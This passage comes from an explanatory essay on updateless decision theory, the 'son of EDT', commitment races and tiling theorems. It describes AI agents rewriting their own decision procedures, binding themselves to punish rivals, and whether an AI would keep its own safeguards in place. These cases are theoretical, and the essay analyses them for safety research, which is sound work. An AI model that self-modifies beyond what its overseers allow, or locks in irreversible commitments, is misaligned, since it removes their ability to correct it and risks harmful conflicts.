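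A more modest starting point is the agent's creation, or shortly afterwards, when it knows the basic facts about its universe. Wyeth asks why the agent doesn't bind itself at that point, and answers that it can't think through every possible commitment at birth. It has to make most of them retroactively, once it has discovered that they are valuable.

Wyeth admits that his own proposal, the son of EDT, has much of the same difficulty. An EDT agent with unlimited power to modify itself might start as soon as it is created, when it knows essentially nothing. He still gives reasons to expect it to do better than UDT, including that it may know a good deal of mathematics by the time it sees any reason to modify itself. He also considers it unsafe to let any newly created agent rewrite itself unless somebody can undo the change and restart it, so he doesn't think the fault lies with EDT. Once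 the agent has matured, perhaps it will make only sensible changes.

The point about mathematics is weaker than it looks, because nothing guarantees that an agent learns the important things first. The argument from anticipated problems is only a few steps long, and an agent could discover it well before it knew much about the world or other agents. The point about restarting is sound, but it leaves the timing to whoever built the agent. Wyeth also considers a prior constructed so that nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever enough to judge them. Such a prior would solve the problem for both UDT and the son of EDT, but he doesn't know of one.

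### Acting on evidence without updating

Demski and colleagues use a modified counterfactual mugging to show that an updateless agent need not ignore what it sees. The predictor's coin is biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Before the final toss, the predictor lets the agent watch several demonstration flips. If the final toss lands tails, the predictor must work out whether the agent would have paid after heads. The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor works this out.

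The predictor may consider only what the agent would have done after the demonstration flips the agent actually saw. Each possible run of flips is then a separate problem with its own payoff. The best policy is to estimate the coin's bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11, the same limit as before. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss after k heads in n flips is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is 9/10 after eight heads in eight flips, so the agent pays, and 11/12 after ten heads in ten flips, so the agent refuses.

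Alternatively, the predictor may average over all the demonstration flips the agent might have seen. If the final toss lands tails, it gives the agent $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would have paid. The chance of seeing ten heads in ten flips is 1/11. Refusing in that case saves the agent an average of 1/11 × 11/12 × $10 = $0.83. But it lowers the agent's chance of getting the $100 after tails by 1/11, which costs it an average of 0.5 × 1/11 × $100 = $4.55. The best policy is therefore to pay regardless of what the flips show, as if the agent had never watched them.

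An updateless agent acts on a piece of evidence when the predictor's forecast also takes that evidence into account, and disregards it otherwise. Demski and colleagues generalise this to say that when the two assumptions under which planning and updating agree hold at least roughly, the agent does best to respond to its observations as an updating agent would. It would therefore follow its evidence unless it saw a good reason not to, and they hope this could limit the damage from a bad prior.

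However, the agent must use the same prior to decide which kind of predictor it faces. If it wrongly believes that the predictor averages over all possible evidence, it will ignore ten heads in a row, or even a thousand. The agent in the lizard example makes this kind of mistake. Its prior includes a connection between Earth and another world, which gives it an apparently good reason to disregard everything it has seen.

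### Possibilities the agent had never thought of

A prior can also leave out a possibility. Macé and colleagues consider an Alice who has never thought of crazy predictors, which dare whatever her policy is. She expects every predictor to swerve if she always dares. When one dares anyway, it occurs to her for the first time that it might be crazy.

If Alice is "closed-mindedly" updateless, she ignores this discovery and drives on. That keeps her consistent over time, but it is clearly undesirable if her prior left out something important. It also isn't always possible, because an agent may face a situation its old plan doesn't cover.

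If she is "open-mindedly" updateless, she asks what prior she *should* have had at the start if she had known that crazy predictors were possible. She then follows the policy that is best by that revised prior, among those consistent with her past actions. Suppose she thinks she should have considered normal and crazy predictors equally likely. Always daring is worth −5 by the revised prior and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves.

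Alice has still not updated in the ordinary way, because her revised prior includes the new possibility but not the evidence that this predictor has just dared. If she decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 5%, always daring is worth −0.5 and she drives on, just as a closed-minded agent would.

Other agents can exploit an open-minded agent. A normal predictor may foresee that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors, revise her prior to one half, and swerve. So it dares in order to make her swerve, and Alice gets −1. If she were closed-minded, a normal predictor would have swerved and she would have gotten 0. Macé and colleagues define an alternative agent that revises its policy only when doing so won't expose it to this kind of exploitation. But if Alice were this agent, she would always have to dare, with an expected loss of 5 by the prior she now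 accepts. Macé and colleagues prove that no agent can always be both unexploitable and optimal by its revised prior, and they prefer the agent that is optimal and sometimes exploited.

Macé and colleagues' proposal handles omissions from a prior better than errors in it. The Alice who met thirty crazy predictors in a hundred had always known they existed but thought they were rare. A crash involves nothing she hadn't already conceived of, so open-mindedness gives her no reason to revise her prior unless she also comes to doubt the principles she used to choose it. Macé and colleagues mention such doubts as a problem for later work.

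### Giving up on an old coin toss

Demski defended a broader kind of open-mindedness in 2024. The entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, describes it as letting an agent change its probabilities in some ways without fully updating on the evidence.

In one of his examples, a predictor tossed a fair coin once, and because the agent lost, the predictor asks it for $100 every week, forever. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid. By the original probabilities, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 every week, including the hundredth. Demski expects many people who would happily pay at first to feel foolish by then. He suggests that an agent should eventually "face facts" about each thing it has learned, though not necessarily at once.

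He also sketches a reason for paying some of the time. Imagine that the two sides of the coin bargain over the policy, instead of each getting a fixed weight of one half. The agent starts with $500 and the predictor will come five times. If the agent pays k times, it ends with 500 − 100k dollars on the losing side and 500 + 10,000k on the winning side. One standard solution to bargaining problems, due to John Nash, maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Counting all the money as gain, the products in millions are

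| Times the agent pays | Losing side | Winning side | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

So it pays twice and then stops. Demski presents this as a toy example, and it has an obvious gap. In a single counterfactual mugging, the side that pays gets nothing from the other, so it has no reason to bargain. He has to assume that the payments are part of some larger deal.

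Demski's main argument for open-mindedness, which doesn't depend on bargaining, is that nobody is certain which prior they endorse. Suppose we had to build an updateless machine to act on our behalf and had narrowed our own prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster, judged by the other. We would want the machine to find out which was right and act on the answer rather than compromise between them forever. He thinks we are in the same position with regard to ourselves.

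### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness about mathematics, doubts that any such compromise avoids the basic difficulty. In 2024 he argued that updatelessness alone can't be relied on to keep sufficiently advanced AI systems from conflict with one another. He thinks that no fully satisfactory version of updatelessness is in sight, and that updateless agents could still bargain very badly.

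Soto starts with a choice the agent faces for each fact it might learn. It can let its later actions depend on the fact, which helps it respond well to its actual situation, or keep them independent of the fact, which stops others from steering it by controlling what it learns. In Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does will never crash, but the other driver can exploit this by daring. A driver who dares regardless can't be exploited this way, but she crashes if the other driver does the same.

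If an agent learns everything first and then decides what to use, other agents can influence that decision whenever it depends on what the agent has learned. If it doesn't depend on that, the agent might as well not have learned anything. By the same reasoning, Soto resists Demski's proposal that an agent should update about which prior it endorses, because some other agent might punish that update and there is no general way to tell safe updates from unsafe ones. When proving results, Demski was content to assume that such punishments don't occur, provided that the resulting theory copes reasonably well when they do.

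Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent would fear information. He thinks such an agent can learn whatever it likes, because it will respond to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent need not avoid knowledge, but he worries about how the past self decides which responses to want. No rule settles this independently of the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. Soto's reply seems right, because Yudkowsky's point shows that updateless agents don't harm themselves by learning, but not that their policies will be compatible.

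Soto also compares updateless agents to gamblers who always stake everything on the bet with the highest expected value. Their average winnings are large, but most of them go broke. Updating agents may earn less per encounter but survive longer. But other agents may also exploit updating agents until they have little left. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

### Commitment races

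The pressure to bind oneself early gets worse when two agents can respond to each other's commitments. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the result as a race. In Chicken, the first driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can see it and has to swerve. Agents who choose only by consequences give way to credible commitments they have learned about, so each wants to commit before learning of the other's. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once.

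"First" here refers to logical order rather than time. If an agent thinks hard enough about another agent to work out what the other has committed to, it is already responding to that commitment, whichever of them was built earlier. An agent can therefore lose its advantage just by thinking about its opponent.

Alice's game shows how a race to commit can go wrong. Let c be the probability, given that Alice commits to daring, that the other driver has done so too. Committing is worth −10c to her. If she thinks for longer and the other driver commits in the meantime, she gets −1, so she does better to commit at once if c is below 1/10. To Alice, a driver who has already thrown away his wheel is just like a crazy predictor. If each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has committed, both commit, each expecting to lose 0.5, and both lose 10.

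EDT gives some protection here that CDT doesn't. An EDT agent who thinks the other driver reasons as she does will take her own commitment as evidence that he is making the same one. With these payoffs, the protection works if this evidence brings c above 1/10, and between exact twins c is 1. But the protection weakens as the agents become less alike, and agents who are less alike are also more likely to disagree about what outcome is fair.

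*The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems each think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who tries to bully them. One regards any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution would give as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard formula for dividing the gains. Years later they meet, each makes a demand that the other has bound itself to punish, and neither can back down.

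One objection is that clever agents would see this coming and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that all of them would gain if everyone learned more first, but each gains individually by committing sooner, so they may commit before they are clever enough to commit well. He also considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people care about their reputations and find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might only have to alter its code. When he first heard about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he has since been glad that he couldn't really commit himself to anything.

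He was not certain that the problem was serious, and attempts to resolve it have been inconclusive. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, from April 2025, proposed that an agent should refuse to simulate its opponent until it has committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

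In the example of the biased coins, the agent's only loss from waiting was the visits it missed. In a race, where other agents are making commitments that a son of EDT will have to live with, waiting can also worsen the terms of every later encounter. Macé and colleagues developed open-mindedness partly because they worry that such races will put early AI systems under pressure to become updateless before they have thought of all the relevant possibilities.

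### What the agent has already computed

The same difficulty is worse for mathematical facts. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers muggings that use a digit of π instead of a coin. If the agent bets on digits as it bets on coins, consistency seems to require a fixed prior about mathematics. The agent would then have to keep paying even after the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Wyeth strongly objects that such an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever just because it was once wrong about mathematics.

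It is unclear how an agent could ignore what it has computed. With a coin, a designer can keep the observation away from the part of the agent that chooses the policy. But choosing a policy takes computation, and the agent may work out the digit in the process. The predictor has a similar problem. It can learn what the agent would do after heads by running the agent's program with the input "heads". But to learn what the agent would do if an odd digit were even, it has to deceive an agent that can compute the digit. It would need to alter the part of the agent's reasoning that checks the digit, and Soto points out that nobody has a principled way to identify that part.

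Going back to earlier mathematical beliefs is also risky because those beliefs may be very poor. Demski and colleagues work with logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and others for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them as computation proceeds. Early on, these probabilities can be almost anything. Suppose an agent that has barely begun to think assigns, for no good reason, a 97% chance to the digit being on the side where it has to pay. It values a policy of paying at $100 − $110 × 0.97 = −$6.70, so it binds itself to refuse. With a little more thought, it would have settled on 50% and valued the same policy at $45.

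With coins and forecasts, an agent could list its possible observations in advance and choose a response to each. Demski and colleagues find no such list for computation, because an agent that thinks for longer revises its probabilities for many statements rather than just adding new facts to a list. They therefore replace the observation with the agent's entire state of belief, so that a policy assigns an action to every such state. But at any stage a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement describing its entire state of belief would be far longer than any of them. They report that unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat deals with this problem, but several other problems remain.

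### How long to think first

Garrabrant has proposed a way to define updatelessness about computation. The part of the agent that chooses the policy gets a small, fixed amount of computing power and takes into account whatever it can work out within that limit. It treats the results of harder computations as future observations, and chooses a policy that assigns an action to each way those computations might turn out.

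This addresses the worry about 2 + 2, since an agent can easily calculate that sum within any reasonable limit. The trillionth digit of π is beyond such a limit, so the agent commits to paying in a mugging that depends on that digit, and it still pays once it has enough computing power to calculate the digit.

Such a policy is equivalent to a single program that performs the harder computations and then acts on the results. So a weak agent chooses which program to run when it becomes stronger. Garrabrant observes that this is also what makes the stronger agent the *son* of the weaker one. If an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, its later self is updateless about everything its earlier self couldn't compute.

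This matters for the choice between the two readings of updatelessness. In the coin cases, one could describe UDT's verdicts by choosing a prior, without mentioning any earlier agent. On Garrabrant's account of computation, the prior consists of what some limited agent could work out, and that agent also needs a method for comparing policies. He notes that UDT leaves the method open and that people often take it to be EDT. If it is EDT, the updateless agent is a son of EDT, chosen by an EDT agent that had very little time to think.

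Wei Dai, who had suggested something similar in 2011, objected that somebody still has to decide how much time the parent gets. With too little time, its probabilities are so unreliable that it may choose a terrible policy, and with too much, it learns facts that weaken its bargaining position with other agents. After an agent's first arbitrary guess about a digit, it may sensibly assign each possibility a probability of one half for a long time before it finds the answer. For a digit that is easy to compute, that period may be very short, and for facts about what other agents will do, the agent may not know when it ends.

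Dai also foresaw a commitment race among the agents' builders. Each builder could gain by giving its agent less time to think than would otherwise be best, so that the agent commits sooner and avoids learning what the others have committed to. He said he would like to avoid this but didn't know how. Garrabrant planned to leave the thinking time adjustable and to look for proofs that an agent with enough of it does well on sufficiently distant problems. He accepted that this doesn't determine how much time to allow. Such a proof would give little help to a builder who expects to meet a rival soon, since it covers only problems that are far enough away.

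## Does the self-modification come to rest?

An EDT agent that has rewritten itself may later be able to do so again. If its successor also has reason to change, and so does the successor's successor, then "son of EDT" refers to only one stage in a series. A decision procedure *tiles* if an agent that uses it has no reason to replace it, so the same procedure repeats over time, like tiles on a floor.

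Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of an agent's trust in its later self. An agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. They study tiling to learn when an AI system would leave its own safeguards in place.

Updating EDT doesn't tile. Before a counterfactual mugging, an EDT agent would pay up to $45 to become an agent that pays the mugger. Its reversal in XOR blackmail is another sign of this instability. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) describes tiling as a severe requirement that rules out most existing decision theories.

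Failing the tiling test can count against a theory, but passing it can't show that the theory is right. An agent that doesn't care what happens passes because it never prefers to modify itself. So does an updating agent that is sure it will never meet a predictor or a copy.

### A robot with a soldering iron

Demski and colleagues represent a self-modification as an action that forces the agent to respond in certain ways to certain later observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For example, a robot that can modify its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

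Suppose the robot expects a counterfactual mugging this afternoon, with the usual $10 to pay and $100 to gain. In the morning it can carry on as usual, solder in a circuit that will make it pay after heads, or pretend to solder. By its probabilities that morning, its policies have these values:

| In the morning | Planned response to heads | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Refuse | $0 |
| Carry on | Pay | $45 |
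| Solder | Refuse | $45 |
| Pretend to solder | Refuse | $0 |
| Pretend to solder | Pay | $45 |

The third policy is worth $45 because the new circuit overrides the plan to refuse. Its *effective* policy is the last one in the table, "pretend to solder, then pay", which has the same outward behaviour without self-modification. In general, one finds the effective policy by replacing each self-modifying action with its double and writing the forced responses into the policy, until no self-modifications remain. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends and always gives the same answer. This assumption excludes endless loops of modifications, and pairs of modifications whose result depends on which comes first.

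They also need an assumption about fairness. Yudkowsky had argued that a decision problem may fairly punish agents for walking east, since any agent can walk another way, but not for the details of how they think. Demski and colleagues turn this into a condition on the agent's expectations:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E_p(u | π* = π₁) = E_p(u | π* = π₂).

Here eff(π) is the effective policy of π, and the rest of the notation is as in UDT 1.1's rule. Loosely, the agent expects two policies with the same outward behaviour to do equally well.

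The proof that UDT 1.1 tiles is then short. Every policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that includes none and produces the same outward behaviour. By fairness, the two policies are worth the same, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. It may still be indifferent, as the robot is among the three policies worth $45. If soldering cost a dollar, the robot would leave itself unmodified and still pay.

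The EDT agent is in the same situation and may have the same beliefs about fairness. It too would be content to carry on and pay, but it knows it will refuse if it carries on. So it compares $45 for soldering with $0 for carrying on.

Fairness concerns what the agent believes, so an evidential agent can violate it even if nobody rewards or punishes self-modification. Suppose the agent thinks that careful agents are more likely than careless ones to rewrite themselves. It believes that 10% of the agents that rewrite themselves have a hidden fault that will cost them $100, compared with 30% of the others. Rewriting itself is then good news worth $20, even if the change does nothing. An updateless evidential agent with these beliefs would strictly prefer to modify itself, for much the same reason that infected agents' habits mislead evidential agents in the parasite problem. So the theorem doesn't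 guarantee that such an agent will be stable in every problem that an outsider would call fair.

### Trusting a choice one can't foresee

Demski and colleagues find the result for UDT 1.1 unsatisfying because a single calculation settles the whole policy. The agent that pays in the afternoon only carries out what the morning's calculation chose, so the earlier agent has no later decision to trust. Running the calculation again in the afternoon doesn't help much, since the agent still isn't reasoning about another version of itself.

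In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed the Vingean Principle, that a result about tiling should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do. The agent must base its trust on something more general that it knows about its later self. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that trusting somebody is easy if you can foresee exactly what they will do, but that such foresight is unrealistic.

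Earlier attempts had difficulty with this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on a proof that the action meets some standard. Such an agent would ideally prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, but Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Other researchers found a way for probabilistic agents to reason about themselves, but it let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. Under the Vingean Principle, an agent shouldn't need that foresight.

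UDT 1.0 is a better test because it chooses one action at a time and may be uncertain about its other choices. But it doesn't tile without further assumptions. In the button experiment, for example, it may press red twice even though it would gain by forcing itself to press green twice.

The simplest remedy is to assume that such coordination failures never arise. Demski and colleagues assume that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then the agent judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as the action it actually takes. Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly preferred to solder. By fairness, the effective version of its policy would be just as good overall. The assumption then implies that UDT 1.0 judges pretending to solder to be at least as good as soldering, which contradicts the strict preference.

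This proof is valid, but it assumes away nearly everything that made trust difficult. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent trusts itself here only because they assumed it believes its decisions are good, and they call that assumption unjustifiable.

Their main theorem asks the agent to reason about its own procedure. To keep the proof manageable, they allow each self-modification to change only one later response, and not to force further modifications. For the robot, the argument runs:

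1. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder on the supposition that the robot will pay after heads anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a morning action without self-modification and a response to heads.
3. The robot can do at least as well as that combination if it picks the right morning action and responds to heads with *whatever the best combination contains*, even if it hasn't worked out what that is.
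4. The robot is certain that the response in the best combination is also the one that looks best when it considers heads alone.
5. The robot is certain that it will respond to heads with whatever looks best when it considers heads alone, because that is UDT 1.0's rule. Supposing that it will do so therefore adds nothing.

So soldering is worth no more than the best action that leaves the robot unmodified. The robot needs to know how it will make decisions in the afternoon, but not what it will decide.

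An updating EDT agent fails at the fifth step. It knows that after heads it will refuse, because refusing looks best *given* heads. The self-knowledge that lets the UDT robot trust its later self makes the EDT agent want to solder. Learning more about itself won't make the EDT agent stable, because its distrust of its later self is accurate.

### Which assumptions carry the weight?

The fourth step still assumes that the agent's choices don't need coordinating. This assumption excludes the button experiment, where the best response to one observation depends on the response to the other. It is weaker than the earlier assumption about whole policies, because it concerns only pairs of choices and the agent must still reason its way to trusting itself.

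The third step is the most doubtful. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent needn't know what its later self will choose, but it must either know the value of that choice exactly or overestimate it. They think this nearly violates the Vingean Principle.

If the agent underestimates its later self, it has reason to interfere. Suppose it calculates now that one of two investments will bring in $100 and the other nothing. It must choose between them tomorrow, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will make a mistake when it repeats the calculation and pick the wrong one. Leaving the choice until tomorrow is then worth $90 on average, so it would pay up to $10 to settle the choice today. This is sensible, and an agent with limited computing power will often have such doubts.

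The proof still holds if the agent overestimates its own reliability. An agent that wrongly thinks it never makes mistakes will leave tomorrow's choice to its future self and lose $10 on average. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent will trust itself, even though that trust may be misplaced.

Demski and colleagues have two other worries. First, the agent has to estimate its own estimates, which can lead to contradictions without careful rules for how its beliefs may refer to themselves. A known framework handles this, but no real computer could run it. Second, they regard the limits on self-modification as severe. They expect to relax these limits only partly, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good when some of the consequences are always still to come.

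These difficulties come largely from computational uncertainty, and none of the paper's tiling theorems covers an agent with such uncertainty. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra requirements on the agent's beliefs would help. For example, its expectation of a sum should equal the sum of its expectations of the terms, and if it believes that every number has a property, it should believe that each particular number has it, however large the number.

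### Later versions

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the doubtful assumption about the value of later choices. If the agent underestimates that value by at most ε, then it prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The original argument uses the assumption only once, so the error does not grow in the conclusion. In the investment example, ε is $10, which is also the most the agent would pay to fix its choice in advance.

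This much is easy to check, but the document also argues that for a suitable learning agent, the average error shrinks to zero over time. That would be a much bigger advance, and it needs independent checking. The main version of the argument also assumes that the agent's response to one observation is no evidence about its response to another. One proposed way to avoid this assumption gives up the guarantee that the agent finds the best policy overall, and another requires the agent to explore. The average error can also shrink to zero while a few large errors keep occurring at longer and longer intervals. For example, if an agent wants to rewrite itself only on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on, its average temptation shrinks to zero, but it may still rewrite itself.

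Demski has published one sequel, *Communication & Trust*. His *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) explains that the original paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class, with known effects that never fail. In the sequel, the agent gives every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage itself through ordinary actions, and a modification may go wrong. Demski calls it an incremental improvement. The idea grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion about communication between instances of UDT, and Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) record that his first proof sketch was wrong. In *Coherent Care*, from February 2026, he was still trying to narrow his ideas down to an achievable next theorem.

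### Does the son of EDT settle down?

Soto argues that an agent can be completely stable, meaning that its son would be identical to it, only if it is completely updateless and keeps its present prior forever.

A variant of counterfactual mugging shows why. Suppose the agent will later learn a fact that it is unsure of now. If the fact turns out one way, which has probability h, a predictor will ask the agent for $10. If it turns out the other way, the predictor will give the agent R dollars, provided the agent would have paid the $10 if asked. Committing to pay is worth (1 − h)R − 10h, which is positive if R is greater than 10h/(1 − h). Even if h is 99%, a reward above $990 is enough. So for any fact that an agent plans to update on, there is a possible predictor that would give it a reason to commit before learning it.

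This argument only requires that the predictor be possible, but an agent modifies itself only if it *expects* to meet such predictors often enough to make the change worthwhile. Soto is therefore right about stability under all possible expectations, but an agent that expects few predictors can be stable in practice while still updating. Conversely, the theorem for UDT 1.1 shows that complete updatelessness is enough for stability if the agent's expectations are fair.

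Whether the son of EDT stops modifying itself depends on how thoroughly the parent changes itself. If the parent replaces its whole procedure with "carry out the policy that is best by the probabilities I have now", the son is in effect UDT 1.1 with the parent's probabilities at that moment as its prior. Given fairness, the son then has no reason, by its own prior, to modify itself again.

Now suppose the parent binds itself for each problem only when it hears about it. On Monday it gives rain on Wednesday a 50% chance. On Tuesday it will see a forecast that puts the chance at either 95% or 5%, which on Monday it considers equally likely. If it rains on Wednesday, a predictor will ask the agent for $10. If it stays dry, the predictor will pay the agent $100 with certainty if the agent would have paid the $10 whichever forecast it saw, with 50% probability if it would have paid after only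 one of the forecasts, and not at all if it would have paid after neither.

By Monday's probabilities, a policy of always paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. But if the agent waits until Tuesday and sees a 95% chance of rain, binding itself to pay looks like a loss of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = $7, so it doesn't. It binds itself only after the other forecast. Judged on Monday, this way of proceeding is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.025 × 10 = $24.75, which is $20.25 less than always paying. (The 0.025 is the chance of rain after a forecast of 5%.)

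Monday's agent therefore doesn't trust Tuesday's to make its own commitments, even though both use EDT and want the same thing. If Monday's agent foresees the problem, it will want to settle Tuesday's commitments as well. An agent that binds itself one commitment at a time keeps finding reasons to bind itself more completely, and in general only the fixed prior that Soto describes ends this process.

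Soto thinks real agents are more like collections of rules of thumb that survived selection, and that the process is very unlikely to produce complete updatelessness. People do have local versions of it, such as the urge to punish wrongdoers even when punishment no longer does any good. He also questions whether a person's present state of mind determines a policy for the whole future. For example, somebody planning several moves ahead in a board game may find that a planned move is illegal and have no plan for what to do instead.

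Soto expects what he calls slow-learning policy selection, in which a small part of the agent, with little computing time, recommends policies for the rest to follow. This part learns much more slowly than the rest, so it may recommend paying in counterfactual muggings for a long time before its recommendation changes. This seems to describe people better than a fixed prior does, but such an agent doesn't tile. Paying remains worthwhile by the agent's original probabilities, so an agent that foresaw the change would want to stop the small part from learning. Soto accepts this as part of the trade-off between updating and not updating.

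Demski hopes for a better compromise. *Seeking Collaborators* suggests that open-minded updatelessness might let an agent serve a prior it doesn't yet know, just as ordinary updatelessness lets it serve a known one. An earlier agent that was unsure of its prior could then trust a later one to revise it. This would answer Soto only if the earlier agent also approved of how the later one revised the prior, and a proof would need to specify when the earlier agent would approve.

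### Is the son of EDT a theory at all?

Wyeth concedes that the son of EDT isn't a clean decision theory. Because EDT doesn't tile, the agent may keep changing itself in increasingly arcane ways and end up with a policy that nobody can understand. He suspects it won't be that bad. Even if no single theory covers everything the agent does, one can work out how it behaves in the problems that matter. He wouldn't be surprised if the part of rational choice that can be unified looked like EDT and the rest like the son of EDT.

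Wyeth concedes too much about an agent that changes itself once, at no loss to itself, in a way that covers every future problem. The agent's rule fits in one sentence, and anyone who knows what the agent knew when it changed can work out which choices follow from it. The arcane series arises when an agent makes partial changes at different times, using different probabilities each time. Predicting such an agent requires knowing every change it made and what it believed on each occasion. Analysing it problem by problem is then the best available method, but this gives no assurance about the next problem.

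Even the one-sentence rule is incomplete unless it specifies when the agent modified itself, because the result depends on what the agent knew at that time. An agent that hasn't yet modified itself can use the rule to decide what to do now only by applying EDT. The son of EDT is therefore better described as a consequence of EDT than as a rival to it.

Garrabrant objects to relying on "son of" theories in general for two reasons. First, he considers them opaque, because we have to work out what agent X would turn itself into and then what that new agent would do, and we probably understand the new agent much less well than X. Second, he considers them unmotivated. He argues that important ideas get short names of their own, so if we had a good reason to like the son of X, we probably wouldn't call it "the son of X".

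A commenter on Garrabrant's post replied that anyone who trusts X's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, and that anyone who doesn't trust them is in trouble anyway. On this view, studying the son of X is no more necessary than studying any other decision X will make. The commenter agreed that the son of X is unsatisfying to think about, but took this as a reason to think about X and didn't think it made X a bad agent to build.

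The reply largely answers the charge that the successor is unmotivated. If EDT is right about what to do, its own reasons for adopting the successor are enough. Opacity isn't peculiar to self-modification either. On Garrabrant's own account of computation, an updateless agent carries out a program that a weaker agent chose without being able to foresee what the program would do.

But trusting X's decisions has to include trusting this one, and people who trust X in ordinary matters may not go that far. An agent can often learn from an ordinary mistake, whereas a bad self-modification may prevent it from correcting itself. A 1% chance of a single $100 mistake costs $1 on average, but if the agent would repeat the mistake every day for a thousand days, the average cost rises to $1,000.

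One can also trust how an agent reasons without trusting what it believes. In Demski and colleagues' terms, a builder trusts an agent if, by the builder's own probabilities, the builder wouldn't prefer to modify it. An EDT agent might bind itself to refuse in counterfactual muggings because it wrongly thinks the coin is heavily biased towards heads. It would have reasoned correctly from its beliefs, but a builder who knows that the coin is fair would still prefer that it had learned about coins before binding itself.
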